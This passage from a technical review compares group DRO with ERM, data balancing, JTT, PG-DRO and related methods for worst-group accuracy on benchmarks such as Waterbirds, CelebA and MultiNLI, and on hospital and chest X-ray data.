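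The same adjustment should help less on Waterbirds, where a lower threshold for waterbirds helps one minority group at the expense of the other.

An engineer deciding whether group DRO is worth the extra effort should compare it with an ERM model whose threshold has been tuned on the same validation data. On CelebA, group DRO gains 53 points over an unadjusted ERM model, but tuning the ERM model's threshold achieves nearly all of that gain without retraining.

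## Independent comparisons on shared benchmarks

Comparisons by researchers who did not invent the methods are less likely to favour one through uneven tuning, provided every method gets the same number of attempts.

### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with simpler ways of balancing the data. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained a model five times with each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even ERM, which did not train on group labels, benefited from them. For CivilComments, they trained with four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the eight identities.

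The table gives average worst-group accuracy over the five runs. Importance weighting here means drawing examples from small classes or groups more often.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Undersampling by class | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Importance weighting by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
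| Undersampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Importance weighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On every dataset except MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that train on group labels were not statistically significant. Averaged over the other three datasets, group DRO and importance weighting by group both scored 81.3%, undersampling by group scored 82.2% and ERM scored 75.5%. Training on group labels therefore added about six points, whether the labels were used for group DRO or to balance the data. Undersampling was also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

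Undersampling by class did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can discard too many examples from the worst group. In Waterbirds, for instance, balancing the classes means cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. A random cut would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### What MultiNLI shows about discarding data

On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 8.4 points higher than the next best method. Undersampling by group keeps 1,521 sentence pairs from each of the six groups, or 4.4% of the training data, and it beat ERM by only 1.3 points. On CelebA, undersampling keeps even less of the data, 3.4%, yet comes close to group DRO. How much discarding data hurts accuracy therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn from them. A pretrained image network already has good features for recognising hair and birds, while learning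 to judge whether one sentence contradicts another probably takes many more examples.

Idrissi and colleagues also point out that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn other features to classify the remaining 93%. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but the loss of useful data cancels most of the benefit. Group DRO's changing weights allow a milder correction.

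Importance weighting keeps all the data, but it did little better than undersampling. Idrissi and colleagues argue that stopping early makes the two methods similar, because the model has not yet trained on all the majority examples. The best run on MultiNLI stopped after two passes. If each pass draws as many examples as the dataset contains, the model had trained on about 64% of the largest group by then, and on each of the 1,521 rare entailments about 45 times. That is still far more majority data than undersampling leaves, so unused majority examples can't fully explain the similar results. The model may also have memorised the rare examples after so many repetitions.

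This account of MultiNLI remains a conjecture. To illustrate it, the researchers picked one pair of sentences: in the first, the narrator remembers who brought the coffee, and in the second, the narrator has forgotten. The group DRO model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, and its prediction was sensitive to the word "remembering". The models trained with undersampling and with importance weighting both misclassified it.

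### Choosing the model

The rule for choosing a model mattered more than the training objective. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's mean score over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM scored 73.5% when chosen by worst-group accuracy. An engineer who can label groups only in the validation data may therefore do better with ERM than one who trains with group DRO but chooses the model by average accuracy.

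Regularisation also mattered, and its effect fits the theory. When the researchers allowed only the weakest penalty and no early stopping, the mean score fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for importance weighting by group, but only 1.5 for undersampling by group. Undersampling then led with 77.3%, compared with 70.2% for group DRO.

Group labels also made tuning easier. Group DRO's five best combinations of settings were within two points of one another on every dataset, while the five best for importance weighting by class on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. An engineer who can do only a few training runs is therefore less likely to get a poor model if the training data have group labels.

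Class labels may be enough for choosing when to stop training. Yang and colleagues tested 14 stopping rules that need no group labels. The best rule was to stop when validation accuracy on the worst class peaked. Averaged over 12 datasets, this rule gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below that of the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. The rule suits CelebA because blond men, the worst group, belong to the rare class.

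### Rankings for different kinds of imbalance

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models in all. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and then trained the best combination with three random seeds. They ran the comparison with and without group labels. Without the labels, methods such as group DRO treat each class as a group.

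The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues also used. The first figure is without group labels and the second is with them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% / 69.1% | 57.6% / 62.6% | 63.2% / 63.7% | 66.4% / 66.8% |
| Importance weighting | 71.9% / 86.9% | 69.6% / 89.7% | 59.3% / 72.5% | 64.2% / 68.8% |
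| Group DRO | 73.1% / 78.6% | 68.3% / 89.0% | 61.5% / 70.6% | 64.1% / 76.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% / 91.0% | 73.7% / 90.4% | 64.4% / 69.6% | 63.8% / 68.5% |

The second figures are somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the test data. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, so its five-point rise on CelebA comes entirely from how they chose the model. The other methods mostly gained much more, and group labels clearly helped them.

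With group labels, the results support those of Idrissi and colleagues. Importance weighting averaged 70.8% over all 12 datasets, group DRO 69.6% and ERM 62.0%. Group DRO was again the best method on MultiNLI. Without group labels, it did worse than ERM on that dataset, probably because MultiNLI's three classes are already equally common, so balancing them changes nothing.

Group DRO's low score on Waterbirds may be partly because the search did not cover the strength of the penalty on large parameters, only the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for the group weights. On the same dataset, the best group DRO model of Idrissi and colleagues used the strongest penalty they tried. However, importance weighting also benefits from regularisation, and it reached 86.9% in the same search.

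Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by their main kind of imbalance. Existing methods consistently helped with spurious correlations and rare classes. They helped little when some values of an attribute were rare, and not at all when the test data contained attribute values missing from training.

To find out why, the researchers balanced the data separately for the features and for the final layer. The table gives the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

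| Main kind of imbalance | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute value | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute value missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, this agrees with the earlier finding that group DRO mainly improves the final layer. For rare attribute values, the features seem to need improvement, and balancing the data provided only a small part of that improvement.

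NICO++ is a harder test, with 60 object classes and six contexts, such as grass or dim light. Some combinations of class and context have no training images. With group labels, group DRO scored 37.8% on the worst group and ERM scored 37.6%. The similar result is expected, because a training objective can't give more weight to a group that has no training images.

### Groups with eight training images

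The April 2026 paper *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares correction methods on groups much smaller than those in Waterbirds. In eight of its nine tests, each minority group has eight training images and two validation images.

The tests use five image datasets. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the model must judge the brightness of a small square, and the misleading attribute is the brightness of the background, which usually matches the label. In Smiling, the misleading attribute is the strength of a watermark, and in Blond it is the person's sex. In Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue with and without breast cancer, it is the hospital. In Follicles, which contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, it is the size of the follicle. All the datasets except Follicles come in two versions. Both classes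 contain a minority group in the symmetric version, but only one does in the asymmetric version.

The researchers trained one network per test with ERM, starting from random parameters, and then tried to correct it. For group DRO, they tried five penalty strengths and chose the model with the highest validation accuracy averaged over the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

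| Test | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
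| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group DRO did better than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine tests. Its mean score was 48.4%, compared with 35.8% for last-layer retraining and 22.3% for ERM. But last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage, because it works best on held-out examples and here it had to reuse training images, usually eight from each group. Most of the networks already classified those images correctly, so the loss was small and the final layer hardly changed. Last-layer retraining did better on Follicles, which provided 93 images per group.

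Group DRO usually took several hundred passes through the data to converge, and sometimes more than a thousand, while last-layer retraining took only a few. Because the datasets were so small, even the longest run took less than two hours.

In the symmetric Smiling test, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%, although average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.3% to 56.3%. The likely cause is the choice of model. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% in the same test when automatically generated group labels, many of them wrong, replaced the true ones. Worse labels should not help, so chance probably played a large part in both results.

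With two validation images per minority group, a poor model can score perfectly on a group by chance. A model that classifies 30% of a group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such models that make their errors independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%.

Group DRO also barely helped on Blond, where its gains of 1.2 and 2.4 points are within the sampling error. It did far better in the original experiments on CelebA, the dataset Blond is taken from, where the training data included 1,387 blond men. Blond may have too few examples of blond men to learn from, though the original experiments also used a larger, pretrained network.

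The most successful method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, had a mean worst-group accuracy of 63.4%. It generates altered versions of the training images and asks an expert to label them. Sidney Bender, a co-author of the study, had helped invent the method, so this part of the comparison is not independent. The method also had extra information, because the researchers replaced the human expert with a model trained on balanced data.

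### Little independent evidence on the VS and tilted losses

None of these three studies tested the VS loss or the tilted loss. Other independent tests of these losses are few and narrow. Chatterji et al. used both losses, but only to tell cats from dogs. Wang et al. and Martinez Gil et al. used the VS loss as a baseline for their own methods.

Yang and colleagues did test methods closely related to both losses. Balanced softmax is equivalent to the LA loss, the version of the VS loss that uses only shifts. Without group labels, its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.4% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 63.6% for importance weighting. The margin loss of Cao and colleagues, another related loss, averaged 56.0%. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about the VS loss's multipliers or its version for groups.

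The method in the comparison most similar to the tilted loss minimises the CVaR, the average of the highest losses. Without group labels, it scored 75.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM, but only 48.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ERM. Its average over all 12 datasets was 57.8%, about two points below ERM's. A mild tilt spreads the weight over more examples and might avoid the large drop on MultiNLI. Still, these results give little reason to expect that giving more weight to high-loss examples will reliably help unlabelled groups.

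### Disagreement between benchmarks

Group DRO's lead over ERM varies between studies of the same dataset. The table gives this lead, in percentage points of worst-group accuracy, for the tuned models of Sagawa and colleagues, the 50-setting search of Idrissi and colleagues, and the 16-setting search of Yang and colleagues. All three used group labels.

| Dataset | Original experiments | 50-setting search | 16-setting search |
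|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| MultiNLI | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.2 |

On CelebA, nearly all of the variation across the three studies comes from ERM, which scored between 47.8% and 79.7%, while group DRO scored between 86.9% and 89.0%. On MultiNLI, each method scored similarly across the studies, so group DRO's lead of about ten points there is better replicated than its leads on the other two benchmarks.

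Yang and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds with ERM after pretraining it on different amounts of data. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. Last-layer retraining raised these figures to 80.4%, 87.2% and 87.5%, so its advantage over ERM alone shrank from 29 points to 5. The researchers didn't repeat this test with group DRO, but its advantage on Waterbirds might shrink similarly.

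In the same study, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On CelebA with group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but worst-class precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Its probabilities also became less reliable, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.3 to 8.0 points. These declines can matter in applications where false alarms do serious harm.

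Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. In Yang and colleagues' results with group labels, for example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but scored 23.7% on NICO++, about 14 points below ERM.

Bell and colleagues set out three conditions a benchmark should satisfy and concluded that some existing benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well a method works. They also judged several methods not robust enough for widespread use. Idrissi and colleagues had raised the related concern that if a model can do well after undersampling has removed most of the training data, the task may be too easy, or the methods that keep all the data may be using it poorly.

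Bell and colleagues advise engineers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, rather than by its average over many benchmarks. For a problem with balanced classes and a rare, mildly misleading attribute, the closest benchmark would be MultiNLI, where the results favour group DRO. If a strong spurious correlation affects most of the data and a pretrained network already has good features, Waterbirds is a closer match, and undersampling is a method to try first because it takes little compute. To judge the similarity, an engineer needs to know which attribute is misleading and how common it is, which usually means labelling at least a sample of the data.

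## Tests with missing, wrong or overly broad group labels

Group DRO and the group version of the VS loss need group labels for training, but these labels are often expensive or unavailable. To label CivilComments, someone has to record every identity that each comment mentions, and some people prefer not to disclose their sex or ethnicity. Even correct labels can be too broad, because the members of a minority group at test time may differ from those in the training data.

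### How a minority can shrink

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied services that learn from their users without knowing which groups they belong to. In their model, a fixed number of new users join each group in every round, and existing users are more likely to leave if their loss is high. A group with high loss therefore supplies less data for the next round, which can raise its loss further.

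In one of their examples, users in the first group have a value of 1, users in the second have a value of −1, and the model predicts a single number for everyone. The loss is the squared error, and a user with a loss of x stays with probability exp(−x). If the two groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If chance then raises the first group's share to 55%, the prediction moves to 0.1, the first group's loss falls to 0.81 and the second group's rises to 1.21. Now 44% of the first group stay, compared with 30% of the second. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the equal split is unstable, so small imbalances like this one grow.

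Their remedy lets an adversary reweight individual examples, up to a limit on the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, a limit of (1/α − 1)² guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's average loss. The engineer must supply α but no group labels. Training ignores examples whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η and minimises the sum of (ℓ − η)² over the rest. In a simulation with two groups, the minority's accuracy under ERM fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the new method kept it at about 80%.

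Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They asked online workers to copy out tweets using these systems, then used 1,000 responses to simulate many rounds. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were assigned, so the test is only a rough guide to how real users would behave.

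### Why high losses don't identify groups

An adversary that can reweight any example can choose examples that have nothing in common except a high loss. For example, the CVaR is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. It is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. But, as with the tilted loss, the selected examples may be difficult or mislabeled rather than members of a minority group.

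When five majority examples in the invented dataset are mislabelled, they make up the entire worst 5% of the data, because their loss of 1.71 is higher than the minority's 1.5. With a threshold of η = 0.95, the objective of Hashimoto and colleagues gives the mislabelled examples 58% of the weight and the minority 42%. Hashimoto and colleagues describe robustness to both unknown groups and outliers as an open problem.

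*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured which examples CVaR training selects on Waterbirds with α = 0.2. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected examples, and at some points only about 20% of that group was selected. The selection kept changing because it depends on the current losses. CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 67.9% to 68.0% on MultiNLI.

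### Training a second model on the first one's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method proposed by Liu and colleagues, selects high-loss examples only once:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes.
2. Find the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model on a dataset that contains several copies of each misclassified example and one copy of every other example.

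Training of the first model has to stop early, because a model that fits every training example leaves no misclassified examples to copy. Early in training, the model has often learned the spurious correlation but not yet memorised the exceptions, so many of its errors come from the minority groups.

JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

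On Waterbirds, the errors of JTT's first model included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of all its errors. About half were waterbirds on water, which belong to the rare class but not to a minority group. They also helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them. Replacing every error with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing how much each group counts, and which examples it picks from a group seems to matter little.

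Keeping the selection fixed also helped. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% for a version that reselected the examples every 10 passes, compared with 88.6% for one that reselected them every 50. Tilting the loss on individual examples also changes the weights as the losses change, so it might be similarly unstable, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Limiting the adversary to simple groups

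*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) keeps an adversary that adapts during training but limits which examples it can single out. The method assumes that a simple feature, such as the background, separates the real groups within each class. Randomly mislabelled examples share no such feature.

The adversary is a small network or a single linear layer. It takes the main model's features for an example and the example's class label, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between updating the adversary, which learns to give high weights to examples with a loss above a threshold, and updating the main model on the weighted losses. A penalty keeps the adversary's rule simple, either by limiting how much information about the features it can use or by keeping its parameters small.

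The table gives worst-group accuracy from the same paper, averaged over five runs. The constrained method is the version that limits information.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Importance weighting by class | 85.8% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
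| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

With the constraint, the method did much better than CVaR but no better than JTT. Importance weighting by class, which also needs no group labels in training, came within two points of both. The classes in all three datasets differ in size, so balancing them already helps. The classes in MultiNLI are equal in size, so JTT's gain of 4.7 points over ERM there must come from something other than class balancing.

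The constrained method's simpler adversary helped most when the researchers randomly changed some of the class labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. The method then did significantly better on the worst group than JTT and CVaR, although the paper shows these results only in graphs. During training, the examples it weighted most heavily also included a larger share of true minority examples than CVaR's did.

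### Wrong class labels in small groups

Wrong class labels can also harm group DRO, because the class label helps define each group. If 1% of the class labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members. Nearly 40% of the examples in this smallest group would then be mislabelled, and group DRO would give them a large weight in training.

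In 2021, Zhai and colleagues proposed another way to handle outliers, called DORO, which discards the highest losses before taking the worst case. In the invented dataset with five mislabelled examples, discarding the top 5% removes exactly those examples and keeps the minority, which has the next-highest 5% of losses. But if all the labels are correct, discarding the top 5% removes the whole minority. The engineer therefore needs a good estimate of how many labels are wrong.

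### Group labels for some of the examples

Sometimes only a small part of the training data has group labels. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, assign the remaining examples to groups in the way that gives the model the highest worst-group loss. An example may be split between groups, but each group's total share must be close to its share among the labelled examples. If the true assignment is among those allowed, the resulting loss is an upper limit on group DRO's loss with the true labels, so lowering it limits how high the true worst-group loss can be.

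Suppose that none of the 100 examples in the invented dataset has a group label, but the engineer knows that the minority makes up 5% of them. The worst-case assignment puts the five examples with the highest loss in the minority group. When the class labels are correct, these five are the true minority, and the objective equals group DRO's. If the dataset includes the five mislabelled examples, the assignment puts those in the minority group instead.

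Lokhande and colleagues tested the method with group labels for about 10% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on the minority group. Colour is the misleading attribute in the coloured digits.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Adult | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 45% | 68% | 13% |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44% | 40% | 67% | 36% |
| Worst-case assignment | 65% | 49% | 71% | 39% |
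| Group DRO, all group labels | 83% | 80% | 82% | 50% |

Training on only the labelled examples did worse than ERM on three datasets. This is unsurprising for Waterbirds, where the labelled part had only five images from the smallest group. The worst-case assignment did better than both, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it closed less than a quarter of the gap between ERM and group DRO with full labels.

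### Estimating the missing labels

Estimating the misleading attribute can work much better. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a separate classifier on a small set with group labels to predict the attribute, such as the background. They then use its probabilities for all the training examples. If it considers a photograph of a landbird 70% likely to have a water background, the photograph counts as 0.7 of an example in one landbird group and 0.3 in the other. The objective is

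min over θ of [ max over g of ( Σ Q_ig ℓᵢ / ñ_g + C/√ñ_g ) ]

where Q_ig is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples. When every probability is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

This method, PG-DRO, used group labels for the validation set only and had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds, 90.0% on CelebA, 78.9% on MultiNLI and 73.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO with labels for all the training data scored 90.7%, 88.7%, 77.5% and 69.1%. The differences are based on three runs, and only the one on CivilComments is much larger than the variation between runs.

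Ghosal and Li also tested whether using the group probabilities was better than assigning each example to its most likely group. Group DRO with the most likely groups scored 88.0% on Waterbirds, three points below PG-DRO. On CelebA, the gap was 1.4 points. ERM scored 63.2% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so most of PG-DRO's improvement over ERM comes from estimating the groups rather than from using probabilities.

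Few labels are needed because the attribute is often common even when a group is rare. PG-DRO still reached 89.4% with labels for 5% of CelebA's validation set, or 988 photographs. If that sample is representative, only about nine show blond men, but the attribute classifier can learn to recognise men from hundreds of photographs of other men.

The large gap between PG-DRO and the worst-case assignment is partly due to differences in how they were tested. Ghosal and Li used the more balanced Waterbirds validation set and chose models by worst-group accuracy, while Lokhande and colleagues first narrowed the choice to the five settings with the highest overall accuracy. Lokhande's group also avoided estimating individual labels because inferring a person's sex or age can violate their privacy. When the attribute is not sensitive and is easy to recognise, estimating it seems better.

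An engineer can also use estimated groups with methods other than group DRO. Project-Probe-Aggregate (2025) infers the groups, then corrects for their frequencies much as the LA loss does for class frequencies.

### When the groups are too broad

A model can have high average accuracy on a group and still fail on some of its members. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* expanded the usual 16 groups in CivilComments to 72 by adding groups for pairs of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.0%, and ERM's from 57.2% to 52.8%. Some fall is almost inevitable, because the 72 groups include the original 16 and the smaller ones are noisier. But a model that does well on broad groups clearly doesn't do equally well on all the smaller groups within them.

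Group DRO also assumes that each group looks the same in training and at test time. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this by changing one minority group in each of three datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training, and seabirds such as gulls and puffins at test time.
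- In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training, and all of them wore glasses at test time.
- In a set of coloured digits, the minority's images were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test time.

The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs. The original Waterbirds results use corrected labels because the standard dataset wrongly labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

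| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed minority | New method, original | New method, changed minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, group DRO lost almost 30 points. Last-layer retraining on the training data lost more, falling from 80.7% to 50.3%. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. The change in the test data is also extreme, since the training data contained no blond men with glasses. On Waterbirds, where the change was to different waterbirds, group DRO lost only 2.4 points.

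The new method guards against changes within groups as well as changes in their proportions. For each training example, it moves the features from the network's second-to-last layer a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It then uses this higher loss to update the group weights and the model as in group DRO. The maximum distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group. It is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

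With two classes and a linear final layer, the most harmful move takes the example straight towards the decision boundary, so training treats each example as if it were ε/√n_g closer to the boundary than it is. Small groups therefore need a larger margin, as they do under the VS loss.

The engineer has to choose ε without seeing the changed minority. Jo and colleagues order each group's training examples along a line by how similar their features are. They hold out the 20% at one end as validation data, then the 20% at the other, and choose the ε with the best minority accuracy on these unusual examples. For Waterbirds, one end had mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. The new method still lost 18 points on CelebA, so allowing for small changes in the features is only a partial substitute for having examples of men with glasses.

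Robustness to changes in group proportions can also fail when the test data come from new places or times. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, group DRO scored 30.4% on the worst region in FMOW's newer test images, compared with 32.4% for ERM. On tissue images from hospitals not in the training data, group DRO averaged 68.5% and ERM averaged 70.6%.

### Group labels for validation

Most methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports worst-group accuracy when few or no validation examples have group labels. Each cell gives the Waterbirds result first, then CelebA.

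| Method | No group labels | 2% labelled | 10% labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 63.9% / 33.6% | 65.8% / 40.4% | 74.1% / 63.2% | 75.5% / 64.7% |
| JTT | 62.7% / 42.1% | 73.9% / 68.3% | 84.4% / 80.3% | 86.6% / 81.3% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 69.3% / 52.4% | 77.6% / 71.2% | 84.9% / 79.9% | 86.3% / 80.9% |

All three methods lost much of their accuracy without group labels. Liu and colleagues found the same for JTT, whose worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA when they chose its settings by average accuracy. ERM scored 72.6% and 47.2% when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, so the group labels in the validation set helped more than JTT's second round of training.

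A few labels can be enough to avoid the worst settings. On CelebA, JTT improved by 26 points with 2% of the minority validation examples, or about four blond men. But with so few examples, the choice of settings depends heavily on chance. In tests by Liu and colleagues, JTT kept its full accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth.

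PG-DRO and the method of Jo and colleagues also rely on worst-group validation accuracy, and the worst-case assignment uses minority accuracy to choose the final model. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues can work without group labels, because an engineer can derive its threshold from an assumed minimum group size. But if that assumption is wrong, the engineer has no labelled group with which to detect the mistake.

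## Studies on medical, demographic and language-model data

Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, so medical data often come with the group labels that group DRO needs. Waterbirds was designed with most birds on their usual background, so researchers knew which shortcut a model would take and which images would expose it. When a model does badly on elderly patients, by contrast, the cause could be a shortcut, too few examples, wrong labels or illnesses that are harder to predict, and a new training objective can't fix all of these.

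### Hospital records

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests group DRO on five prediction tasks from three collections of hospital records. The largest collection covers 212,140 patients, and its three tasks are to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, stay at least a week or return within 30 days. The other two are to predict deaths in intensive care. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. For each group they measured the loss, the calibration error (how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual rates) and the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

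With few exceptions, ERM on all patients was best overall and for every group. In predicting hospital deaths, group DRO's only gain was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. Balancing the groups or training a separate model for each one rarely helped. Choosing settings by worst-group results made little difference, although it had mattered more than the training objective in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

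When the groups were age bands, group DRO did harm, mostly to younger patients. Differences in death rates may explain this. In the largest collection, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90. A model that assigned every patient their group's death rate would have a cross-entropy of 0.04 on the youngest group and 0.17 on the oldest. Group DRO therefore gives most of its weight to the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their deaths as well as the data allow. Of the five versions of group DRO that Pfohl and colleagues tried, the one that subtracted this baseline from each group's loss harmed younger patients least.

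The groups may also have had too much in common for reweighting to help. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background raises accuracy on the majority and lowers it on the minority. But a diagnosis that predicts death in men probably predicts it in women too, so the majority's records are useful for both groups. In their theory of overlapping groups, Chatterji and colleagues give the same reason for keeping majority data.

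One limit of the comparison is that Group DRO had to use the network size and learning rate that had worked best for ERM. Also, even the smallest racial group in the largest collection had 8,189 patients, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that benefits might appear with smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. Rare outcomes also make the results noisy. Only about 170 of the patients aged 18 to 30 died, and a quarter of the data was held out for testing, so the AUC for this group depends on about 42 deaths.

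### Chest X-rays with unreliable labels

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks on two large collections of X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. They again grouped patients by age, sex or ethnicity, and they chose settings by the worst group's AUC. No method, including group DRO and JTT, did significantly better than ERM trained on data with equal numbers from each group. Balancing the data sometimes improved on ordinary ERM, especially in AUC. This agrees with the image benchmarks, where group DRO and balancing usually performed similarly.

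The labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no disease, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group on which the models also did worst. Wrong labels raise a group's loss, so group DRO may give extra weight to the group with the most wrong labels. They also distort the test results, because a model that correctly detects a disease counts as wrong if the program missed it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the age gap comes from the models and how much from the labels.

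The radiologist saw only the reports and not the X-rays, so even this check would miss mistakes in the original diagnoses.

### A group with five training scans

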